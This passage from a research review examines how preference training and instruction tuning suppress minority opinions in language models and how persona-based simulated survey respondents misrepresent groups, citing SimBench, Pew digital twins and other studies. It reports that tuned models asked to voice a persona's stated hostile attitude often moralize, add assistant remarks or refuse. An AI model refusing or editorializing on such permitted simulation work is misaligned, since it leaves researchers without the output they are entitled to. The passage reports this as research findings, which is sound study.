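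If the starting model gives A only 1% of the time, then with β = 1 and 60% of raters in favour of A, the tuned model gives it about 1.5% of the time. Most raters hold this view, but the model almost never gives it. A dominant norm can therefore come from the training text as well as from the raters, and a small β increases the raters' influence over it.

The researchers tested how lopsided real starting models are by drawing pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the starting model assigned one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its word fragments, so if each fragment has a probability of one half, a response that is ten fragments longer is about a thousand times less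 probable.

This is weaker evidence about opinions than it first appears. Opposition to rent control can be worded in thousands of ways, and the probability that a model's output expresses that view is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. One text can therefore be a thousand times less likely than another even if the view it expresses is not rare.

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. Training maximizes the average of r(y) − ln π(y), and the best solution is

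π(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The starting model has dropped out, so a 60/40 preference between two answers produces a 60/40 split from any start.

Applying the method directly damaged the model's text, because almost all possible strings of words are nonsense and the bonus encourages the model to spread its probability over them. The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose from about 7 under standard training to more than 2,300. They therefore restricted the bonus to responses that were reasonably probable under the starting model and kept the usual penalty for the others.

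The restricted version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The best setting for Llama, which used β = 1, also raised its average response length from 108 to 254 tokens and its perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64.

Llama matched the reward model better, but the entropy of its output fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so by that measure its output became less varied. The experiment also compared Llama with its reward model, not with people. If the reward model has already lost a minority's views, matching it more closely won't restore them.

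Other proposals also change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that all good answers become about equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so rarer outcomes receive larger rewards. In a debate, giving all positions equal shares would preserve every one but overstate the support for those held by small minorities.

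### Pooled ratings as a Borda count

With more than two answers, a reward model has to combine comparisons between pairs of answers into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of being preferred over each of the others.

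At the best fit, the average win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for each answer equals the one observed among the raters. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

Suppose that in a dispute about Sunday shopping, 40% of raters prefer closed shops, then short hours, then unlimited hours. Another 35% have the opposite order, and the remaining 25% prefer short hours, then unlimited hours, then closure. If raters compare every pair equally often and the starting model gives the three options equal probability, the results are as follows.

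| Answer | First choice of | Average win rate | Model's share, β = 1 | Model's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 40% | 40% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Short hours | 25% | 62.5% | 45% | 98.2% |
| Unlimited hours | 35% | 47.5% | 30% | 1.6% |

The compromise wins although it has the fewest first-choice supporters, and the most common first choice comes last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda count, which favours answers acceptable to many people over answers that divide them. Short hours may be a good recommendation for a chatbot to make, but a simulated public that almost unanimously wants them is badly wrong, since three-quarters of these raters would rather have something else. Even with β = 1, the model's shares don't match the raters' first choices.

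The count also doesn't measure how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority may be unable to afford college without knowing about the grant.

Suppose that 80 of 100 users lose 1 point of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20 gain 10. Mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 points on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward for leaving it out is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If a model was equally likely to mention or omit the grant before training, it omits it 94% of the time after training with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, it mentions the grant about once in a million answers. The result would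 be the same if the 20 users gained 1,000 points each, because the comparisons would not change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and average benefit produce the same ranking when individual differences affect every answer in the same random way. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, because the comparisons lack the necessary information. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can, under certain conditions, reveal what kinds of raters there are. They also report that the time a rater takes to choose may indicate how strongly the rater feels.

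Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could let the people with the most extreme preferences decide. Raters can also gain from misreporting their preferences under a Borda count.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen reward for every answer, but real reward models score all answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, because fitting the other comparisons can require getting that one wrong. They also explain that near-duplicate answers can change the rewards. Raters usually compare answers written by a language model, so one position may appear in ten paraphrases and another only once.

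### Who the raters are and how their votes count

The choice of raters matters most when opinion is close. If a model starts out giving A half the time and is trained with β = 0.1, it ends up giving A 12% of the time when 45% of raters prefer A, and 88% of the time when 55% do. Replacing ten raters in a hundred can therefore reverse the model's apparent opinion, even though both groups were almost evenly divided.

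Selection can shift a group this much without anyone intending it. OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with the researchers, which may remove careless raters but, on questions of value, can also remove people who disagree. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, add that few organizations have the computing power, data and institutional authority that large-scale training requires, so those few have disproportionate influence over the preferences that models learn.

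Developers can also remove disagreement after they have collected it. Bao and colleagues criticize discarding examples on which raters disagree, since these examples reveal a conflict of values. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace raters' individual choices with the majority's choice.

Labeling each comparison with its raters' majority vote exaggerates the majority's share in the data. If 60% of raters prefer A and three randomly chosen raters vote on each comparison, A wins about 65% of the comparisons. With eleven raters, it wins about 75%. If everyone votes on every comparison, A wins all of them, and the labels no longer show that 40% of raters prefer B.

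The Bradley-Terry model then has no finite best fit, because a larger reward gap always fits the labels slightly better. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains the consequence for direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model. As the gap grows without limit, the probability of B falls to zero however strong the KL penalty is. A minority answer is therefore no longer guaranteed to keep some probability, because that guarantee holds only for finite rewards.

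The same problem can arise when a dataset contains only one rater's choice for each pair of answers, since a single choice looks like unanimity. It may be less severe in practice because different raters judge similar questions, and a reward model that generalizes across those questions can learn from the conflicting choices that opinion is divided. Replacing individual votes with majority labels removes this evidence of dissent before training begins.

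### When a single best answer is the right target

The same concentration that suppresses minority views is useful for many tasks. Suppose that only 60% of raters recognize the correct solution to a tax problem. A model that reproduced their split would be right 60% of the time, while a model with β = 0.1 would be right 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want a model to match the spread of preferences only on questions with no single correct answer. Bao and colleagues accept that standard preference training works for ordinary requests that involve little conflict. Hu and colleagues found that tuned models simulated people better than base models did where people agreed, but worse where they disagreed most.

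This defence also applies to some questions of value, such as a request for a fair compromise on Sunday shopping, but not to simulating the people who disagree about Sunday shopping.

Standard training can't distinguish mistakes from differences in values, because a 60/40 split among raters produces the same reward gap in either case. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to make disagreement visible by having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained the model on both kinds of judgment without labels, the answers explained 53% of the variation in its scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness judgments alone and 77% for harmlessness judgments alone. A wide range of scores can therefore warn developers that raters are applying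 different standards, but people still have to decide whether the minority is mistaken or has a view that the model should be able to express.

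## Whether alignment tuning is the cause

A tuned model might lack minority views because tuning suppressed them or because its base model never learned them. Comparing the two models helps separate these explanations, since they are the same size and learned from the same original text.

### Thirteen pairs of models on SimBench

The broadest comparison of this kind comes from SimBench, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues built from 20 datasets of human answers. The datasets include opinion polls from several continents, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. The researchers tested 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Each model read a question and a description of a group, then predicted what share of the group had chosen each answer.

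The score compares the model's error with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)),

where P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction and U is the equal-shares guess. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than equal shares scores 0. In the earlier example of a public split 55/30/15, equal shares are 0.217 from the public, so models X and Y, both at a distance of 0.40, would each score about −85. In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split exactly evenly.

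The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9. Ten models scored below zero. A later version of the paper ranks the same 45 models, so the scores are for systems from early 2025 or earlier.

The researchers could also test tuned versions of 13 of the base models. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as human disagreement grew, disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, and turned into a loss above that. The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.942, but this figure is based on averages over groups of questions, and single questions vary far more.

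On a question with two answers, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24. The 55/30/15 public has an entropy of 0.89. Many questions people would want to debate therefore fall in the range where tuning makes a model a worse simulator.

Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of tuning's effect comes from narrower answers. They used one regression to predict the entropy of a model's answers and another to predict its score, controlling for the dataset, the model family and the amount of human disagreement. Tuning lowered normalized entropy by about 0.11, and each full unit of entropy predicted a score 15.6 points higher, so the narrower answers lowered the score by 1.74 points (calculated before rounding). With entropy held constant, tuning added 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better and make more use of the group description. The net gain was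 4.72 points, which explains how tuned models can be better simulators overall even though their answers vary less.

The 1.74-point loss is an average that includes many questions on which people agree, so it understates the damage on contested ones. The analysis also counts only lost variety as damage. If tuning moved a model's typical answer towards the raters' views, that harm would be included in the 6.46 points but not counted as damage.

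Some of the base models' advantage on contested questions may come from predicting nearly equal shares for each answer. On SimBench's main set of questions, the average distance between people's answers and an equal split is 0.335. With that as the divisor, a model that predicted equal shares for every question would score 85 on a question that split people 55/45 and −34 on one that split them 95/5. Most base models scored only slightly above zero overall, so their good scores on divided questions may not reflect any knowledge of who disagrees or why.

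The five leading models, all tuned, scored lower when the prompt named a specific group. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political affiliation or ideology, 4.8 for religion, 4.5 for income or social standing, and 1.2 for gender. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop may be smaller on other questions. The leading models also often did worse than a baseline that gives every answer an equal share on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies. Tuning could explain both results, but neither comes from a comparison with base models. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so tuning does not block every unpopular attitude.

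### Speaking as one person and estimating percentages

In SimBench, Hu and colleagues tested base and tuned models differently. For base models, they used the probability the model gave each answer. They asked tuned models to state percentages for the group, because these models' answer probabilities gave much worse scores, often below zero. Stating percentages is a poor test for a simulated debate, in which the model has to speak as one person at a time.

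*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in three pairs of models. It used 59 economics questions from a Pew survey of Americans and compared the models' answers with those of the whole public and of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. In one task, the model answered in its own words as a single interviewee, and a second model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In the other, the model directly estimated the percentage of people who chose each answer. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers.

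| | Speaking as individuals: base | Speaking as individuals: tuned | Estimating percentages: base | Estimating percentages: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model was better at speaking as individuals in all three pairs, and the tuned model was better at estimating in two of them. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimating, came within 0.142. The tuned models' answers as individuals were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models' answers, even though the researchers had made the tuned models' sampling more random.

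Guessing equal shares gives a distance of 0.271 here. Two of the base models beat that only narrowly and Olmo 3 32B did slightly worse, so vagueness is again a problem. But the base models beat the guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on the Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for near misses. They also reproduced the human pattern of which groups differ most from each other better than the tuned models did, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 compared with 0.35 to 0.59. A model that guessed equal shares for everyone would show no differences between groups, so the base models must have learned something about who holds which view.

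Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model may be playing an assistant who is playing a citizen, so the same assistant character shapes every persona. They also suggest that tuning may make all output less varied. Their results do not show which explanation is right. Outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on the strongest models, because companies do not release the base versions.

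*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) goes further and calls simulating people with tuned models a "misinformed default". That is too strong as practical advice because base models are hard to direct.

### Personas with hostile opinions

Lyman and colleagues show that base models are hard to direct. When they asked six base models for four words, five kept writing past the fourth word, and the sixth usually stopped after one.

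The first experiment tested whether models would express an attitude that the prompt had given them. Each persona had an identity and an opinion of some group, such as a Christian who dislikes atheists, and the model had to complete a sentence giving that opinion. The 450 combinations covered gender, race, religion, sexuality, political party and, as a control, favourite colour.

When the tuned models were given the same unfinished sentence as the base models, about 40% of their answers included moralizing and about two-thirds included remarks in the voice of an AI assistant. Each appeared in about 1% or less of the base models' answers. An instruction not to editorialize or respond as an assistant cut the assistant remarks to almost a quarter of answers, but refusals became more common. Even with this instruction, the tuned models' answers matched the persona's stated attitude only about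 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the base models. A third of the personas disliked the group in question, and about a third of the base models' answers contained something negative, compared with only 9% of the tuned models' answers.

The gap between base and tuned models was widest for personas with hostile opinions. The models behaved much alike when the persona liked the group, and the tuned models did slightly better when the persona was neutral. The tuned models were also slightly more consistent when the researchers asked the same personas about cargo shorts. Tuned models can therefore adopt a persona, but they often drop the hostility it requires. The results by topic fit this explanation less well. Consistency hardly differed between base and tuned models for political parties but differed greatly for favourite colours, which developers are unlikely to treat as sensitive.

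In the second experiment, Lyman and colleagues compared the models with people by repeating the task from *Out of One, Many* in which respondents describe Democrats and Republicans in four words. They used the profiles of 1,322 real respondents. Refusals almost disappeared. The base models were more negative than people, and tuning made them more positive than people. Tuning also made the descriptions less extreme, and so less like the human ones. People used harsher words about Republicans than about Democrats, and this difference was smaller in the tuned models' descriptions.

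Tuning brought some results closer to the human data. The tuned models referred to social groups about as often as people did, and the writer's party was usually about as clear from their word lists as from human ones. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current models, but the matched pairs show that tuning changed which opinions appeared as well as how many.

### The contribution of each tuning stage

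Preference training, whose mathematics predicts preference collapse, is only one stage of tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B after every stage. They gave the model prompts from 15 tasks, sampled 16 answers to each, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Share of the base model's variety | Reasoning version | Direct-answer version |
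|---|---|---|
| Change in instruction tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Change in preference training | −4% | −23% |
| Change in reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Instruction tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both versions. The reasoning version, which was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, lost 78% of its variety on a set of prompts about contested values. Making it answer without reasoning first did not restore that variety. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning or preference training, kept 93% of their variety on average.

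In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found preference training more damaging in a different series of models. Liu measured the share of factual questions on which ten sampled answers all meant the same thing. This share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after preference training. Across tuned models, it ranged from 28.5% for Qwen3-14B to 0.5% for a model tuned with the Tülu 3 recipe. The damage therefore depends on the tuning recipe, and some recipes cause very little.

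These two studies measured variety, whereas *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 550 questions about values during training. When the researchers tuned a small Llama model on real users' conversations with an earlier chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Tuning on a different set of instruction examples left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

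Preference training on standard data usually changed the stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair tended to take the same side, so the reward gap between opposing positions was close to zero. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers took different sides, preference training could change the model's values. In ordinary practice, the dominant norm in a tuned model may therefore come more from whoever wrote the example answers, often another model, than from the raters.

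### Skewed pretraining text

Base models also make errors. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested only base models in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, so tuning cannot explain their results. One task was to predict how narrowly defined groups in 17 countries and territories had answered the World Values Survey. The lowest average error among the 35 models, measured as KL divergence, was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar.

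The researchers conclude that simulations of underrepresented populations improve more slowly as models get better. General ability, as measured by standard benchmarks, explained 60% of the differences between models in how well they simulated Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. To see whether training text was responsible, the researchers counted how often each region's ten largest cities appeared in a sample of a billion tokens of web text. The more often a region's cities appeared, the more closely simulation accuracy followed general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

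This correlation shows only that general progress is a poorer guide to accuracy for populations with few mentions, not that models simulate those populations less accurately. The researchers also tested 85 smaller models that differed mainly in size and in the computing power used to train them. The error for Myanmar fell steadily with more computing power, and if the trend continued, it would approach zero with about 83 times as much. Ziems and colleagues warn against treating such extrapolations as precise forecasts. Still, more computing power may help with Myanmar even if general ability is a poor predictor.

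The study compares countries, and a country's majority view can be rare in web text. It does not show whether dissenters within a well-documented country such as Canada are affected in the same way.

### Socially desirable answers

People sometimes give survey interviewers the answer that makes them look good, which is called social desirability bias. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, looked for the same bias in three tuned models. They created 5,441 personas from the 2020 American National Election Study, asked them ten of the survey's questions, and compared their answers with the real respondents' answers.

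The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, often gave a single socially desirable answer for nearly all personas on subjects such as refugees and gay marriage. GPT-4.1-mini gave almost identical answers for everyone on racial diversity and drug addiction. On several questions, Llama-3.1-70B instead overused both the most and the least socially desirable answers and underused the moderate ones that many people had chosen, a pattern that a bias towards socially desirable answers cannot explain.

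The design may have exaggerated the uniformity. The models always gave their most probable answer, so a model that gave an option a 60% probability for every persona would have chosen it every time. But making the sampling more random improved the match only slightly. The researchers also drew each persona's traits separately, so party and ideology could clash more often than they do in real people.

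Rewording the questions helped most. Neutral, third-person wording that asked how "this respondent" would assess a policy generally brought the answers closer to the real ones, so the tuned models could still produce some of the missing views. An opening that promised no judgment and asked for sincerity made the answers more uniform.

Social desirability bias and tuning are hard to treat as rival explanations, because tuning rewards approved answers and could therefore produce the bias. Chapala and colleagues suspect that it does, but they tested no base models. Lyman and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since their tuned models expressed far less hostility than the base models they came from. Some of the bias may also come from pretraining, because people try to look good in what they write online.

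### Question format and model size

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that the order and labels of the options can determine a model's answer to a survey question. This could create a false difference between base and tuned models if one kind were more sensitive to order. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the problem by having the models answer in their own words, without seeing any options. The base models still came closer to the human answers, so order effects cannot account for the whole difference. The prompts might still explain some of it, because base models need a text to continue and tuned models need an instruction.

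Whether the base or tuned version of a model simulates people better depends partly on the model's size. On SimBench, the base version of OLMo-2-7B outscored the tuned version by 2.6 to −21.4, while the tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B outscored the base version by 27.6 to 13.3. Hu and colleagues found that tuning generally helped models above about 10 billion parameters and often hurt smaller ones, perhaps because small models gain less from following instructions.

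Larger models are not always better simulators. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) scored twelve models on 30 tests. GPT-4.1 came last with 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61.0. On average, the GPT-5 models scored less than three points higher than the GPT-4.1 models.

### How much each cause explains

The results of Grief-Albert and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much error tuning adds in models that speak as individuals. Tuning Qwen3-14B raised its distance from the human answers from 0.263 to 0.458, so the increase makes up 43% of the tuned model's error. The same calculation gives 33% for Olmo 3 7B and 36% for Olmo 3 32B. The rest is no larger than the base models' error. This estimate is approximate because tuning may correct some errors while adding others, and it covers only three fairly small models and one subject.

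Skewed text could explain some of the remaining 57% to 67%, but so could limited model size, the wording of the prompts and mistakes in sorting the answers. No study has separated these causes. Social desirability can't be counted as a separate share because it overlaps with the share due to tuning.

The form of the question matters about as much as tuning does. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the tuned Qwen3-14B for percentages instead of individual answers, its distance fell from 0.458 to 0.213, a larger change than tuning had caused. A simulated debate cannot ask for percentages because its agents have to speak as individuals.

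The first premise, that tuning makes disfavoured views rarer, therefore holds best for contested questions and hostile opinions. The evidence that tuning pushes models towards one political side is weaker, because the direction of the shift depends on the instruction examples. Tuning is a substantial cause of the missing views, but on these figures a base model would still misrepresent the views of much of the public.

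## How simulated survey respondents misrepresent minority groups

Asking a model to adopt many different personas might restore some of the range of opinion that tuning removes. But Lyman and colleagues found that tuned models often dropped a hostile opinion that the prompt had stated outright. Most simulations are even more demanding, because the prompt gives facts such as a person's age, race and income, and the model has to supply the opinion.

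To test whether models misrepresent minority groups, apart from any effect of debate, researchers survey one persona at a time and compare each simulated group's answers with those of the real group.

### Larger errors for some groups

For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of members of its own survey panel by giving a language model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers. The model then completed new questionnaires as that person. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the study).

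A simple political lean cannot explain the large errors for both Republicans and Black voters. A model that leaned towards the Democrats would misrepresent Republicans, but the same lean should make Black voters' answers easier to simulate, because most of them support the Democrats.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and the personas varied in sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models estimated these groups' answers less accurately than a method that gives every group the survey's average answer.

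The overall average is a crude estimate of each group's opinion, and a model can do worse than it in more than one way. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group support a rent freeze. The average is 50%, which is 10 points off for each group. A model that estimated 80% and 60% would get the gap between the groups right but miss each group by 20 points, because both estimates are too high. A model that estimated 80% and 20% would also miss each group by 20 points, but because it tripled the gap. Ratto's other results suggest that the models got the group differences themselves wrong, since they rarely reproduced which groups differ most. The average is not a practical alternative, because a person simulating a survey that nobody has run does not know it, but the comparison shows that the personas added more error than information.

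The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This agrees with the drop in scores that Hu and colleagues measured when a prompt named a specific group. However, different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. If every model had simply absorbed one set of dominant norms, their errors should have been more consistently in the same direction.

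### Variation within groups and between groups

The Pew twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while Ratto's models exaggerated them on some topics and compressed them on others. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) found that the median model's group differences were about a fifth of their real size, even though one of its two surveys also came from Pew's panel. Separating the variation within groups from the variation between them makes these seemingly contradictory results easier to reconcile.

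For a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. Like entropy, it splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ w(g) p(g)(1 − p(g)) + Σ w(g) (p(g) − p)².

Here w(g) is group g's share of the population and p(g) is the share of that group who say yes. The first sum measures disagreement among members of the same group, and the second measures how far apart the groups are. The table applies the formula to the two groups in the rent-freeze example and to three invented models.

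| | Group 1 in favour | Group 2 in favour | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| Stereotyping model | 95% | 5% | 0.048 | 0.203 |
| Blurring model | 52% | 48% | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| Uniform model | 98% | 96% | 0.029 | 0.000 |

The stereotyping model reproduces the overall total of 50%, but the share of each group that disagrees with its own majority falls from 40% to 5%. The blurring model keeps plenty of disagreement but does not show that it follows group lines. The uniform model removes variation both within and between groups. Opposition in group 2 falls from 60% to 4%, so that group's majority view almost disappears.

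The word "flattening" can refer to any of these. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson use it when a model makes the members of a group too similar to one another, as the stereotyping and uniform models do. Wang, Shan and Ku use it when differences between groups shrink towards zero, as in the blurring and uniform models. Pew's twins most resemble the stereotyping model, since they gave nearly universal answers and exaggerated group differences.

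A model that gives every persona the most common answer in its group can either exaggerate or erase differences between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another are in favour, the simulated figures are 100% and 0%, and a gap of 20 points becomes 100. If the real figures are 90% and 55%, both simulated figures are 100%, and a gap of 35 points becomes zero. The direction of the error depends only on whether the groups' majorities are on the same side, which varies by topic. In both cases, the simulation leaves out everyone who disagrees with most of their own group.

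### The most common answer as the safest guess

Li, Li and Qiu (2025) propose a reason for this pattern in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. They gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 demographic profiles and asked them two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, one on abortion and one on immigrants without legal status. The abortion question had four substantive positions, from a complete ban to free choice. They found severe homogenization, their term for the underrepresentation of minority opinions within simulated groups.

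Their explanation starts from a model that has to guess the opinion of someone it knows little about. Suppose that a share p of the person's group holds a view, and the model gives that view with probability q. The chance that the guess is right is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

The chance that the model's answer is right changes at a rate of 2p − 1 as q, the probability that it gives the majority view, increases. This rate is positive whenever p, the share of the group that holds that view, is above one half, so the model does best by giving the majority view every time. If 60% of the group holds the view, this strategy is right 60% of the time, whereas answering in the same proportions as the group is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Li and colleagues extend the argument to any number of opinions and compare the result to Heidegger's "Das Man", the anonymous crowd whose opinions people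 adopt without reflection.

The argument holds for training that rewards only correct guesses, but not for next-word training, which favours a 60/40 split in the model's answers when the public splits 60/40. Li and colleagues treat training for accuracy and training for likelihood as having the same effect. Their hypothesis is therefore more convincing for the later stages of training than for pretraining. This fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that base models came closer to real people when speaking as individuals.

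Some simulated groups err in the opposite direction and look too divided. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report four experiments by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer. In the most elaborate experiment, they drew 1,000 people from census records, used about 15,000 of the company's interviews to predict each person's politics, and gave the profiles to GPT-5.4. The simulated Republicans were not conservative enough and the simulated Democrats not liberal enough, so both groups were too close to an even split, as in the blurring model.

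The form of the answers may explain part of this. Morris and colleagues asked for the probability that each person would choose each option, and Wang, Shan and Ku also worked with probabilities. A persona with a 65% chance of approving of a policy counts partly toward both sides when probabilities are used, but it may approve every time if it has to pick one answer. Morris and colleagues could also have blurred the differences between the parties by predicting party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models. Their simulated Republicans may have included more people who had voted for the Democrat than real Republicans do. They estimate that, of their 6.6-point average error for the whole public, 3.6 points came from errors in these predicted traits and 3.0 from the language model.

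### Answering from the label

A persona can change a model's answers without making them more faithful to the person it describes. Wang, Shan and Ku tested this using data from 1,000 respondents to the Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 Americans who had answered an international survey on national identity. Eleven open-weight models predicted each respondent's answers from eight of their answers to other questions and, in most runs, a profile of 15 facts such as race, religion and income. In some runs, the researchers shuffled the profiles so that each respondent's own answers appeared beside someone else's profile.

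In the real survey, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the shuffled runs, the median model produced a gap of 51 points when respondents were grouped by the income shown in their prompts, and the gap was 2 points when they were grouped by their real income.

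The pattern was similar but weaker across all real group differences of at least five points that were unlikely to be due to chance. The median model reproduced 36% of the differences in the Pew survey when the researchers grouped the shuffled answers by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when they grouped the same answers by the respondents' true characteristics. The models mostly answered as the demographic label suggested and made little use of what the individual had said. A common check on simulated samples is whether they reproduce known differences between groups. This result weakens that check, because a model can pass much of it using the labels alone.

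With the correct profiles, the median model reproduced 42% of the differences in the Pew survey, up from 23% with earlier answers alone, but still missed 55%. About one in nine of the differences that the models produced were in the wrong direction.

The errors were much more common for attitudes than for circumstances. The median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes, such as views on what the government is responsible for. A standard regression with the same information reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people's answers to the same questions, which nobody has for a new survey. But its success shows that the profiles and earlier answers contained a good deal of information that the language models did not use.

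The contrast is clearest for religion, where the median model kept 63% of the size of group differences in circumstances but none of the size of group differences in attitudes. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, yet seven of the eleven models made atheists more likely to say so. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to think that the federal government need not prioritize reducing economic inequality, but seven models put the two groups within five points of each other.

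The models made similar errors about ethnic origin in the national identity survey. Six of the models portrayed Americans of Mexican origin as caring less than those of English origin about American ancestry as part of being "truly American". The real respondents reported the opposite. In a simulated debate, such a reversal is worse than leaving the group out, because the participant representing the group argues against the position its members are more likely to hold.

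Ratto's results complicate the distinction between attitudes and circumstances, because those models also erased group differences in reported access to services, which is a circumstance. This may be because models do well only where a label nearly determines the answer. Income strongly predicts whether someone owns shares, but it probably predicts less well how easily they can see a doctor.

Better models reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. In each of five model families, the larger of two models reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the differences in the Pew survey than the smaller one. The best models, including commercial ones, reproduced about 60%, compared with 82% for the regression.

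More information about each person may not help much either. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 preregistered studies that compared a representative American panel with digital twins built from rich data on each member. The twins matched individual answers with 75% accuracy. But if three-quarters of people gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question, a twin could score 75% by always giving that answer, and it would miss every dissenter. Accuracy therefore needs to be compared with simple baselines. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), language models usually did worse than such baselines at predicting individual answers, on several measures of error, and at best tied with them.

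Personas move models away from their default answers. In runs without any earlier answers, adding a profile brought Wang, Shan and Ku's estimates for the whole public 8 to 10 points closer to the real survey. A stranger's profile worked about as well as the right one, so much of the gain came from having any persona at all. But the right profile reproduced 40% of the differences between groups in the Pew survey, while a stranger's reproduced about 1%.

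The second premise, that a persona isn't enough to restore the missing views, is therefore well supported for personas built from demographic facts. It is less clear how much alignment tuning contributes to the problem, because all eleven open-weight models in this study were instruction-tuned and the study didn't include their base versions for comparison. The researchers think the reversed differences could reflect associations the models learned from text, and such errors could begin in pretraining.

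### Where simulated samples match the public

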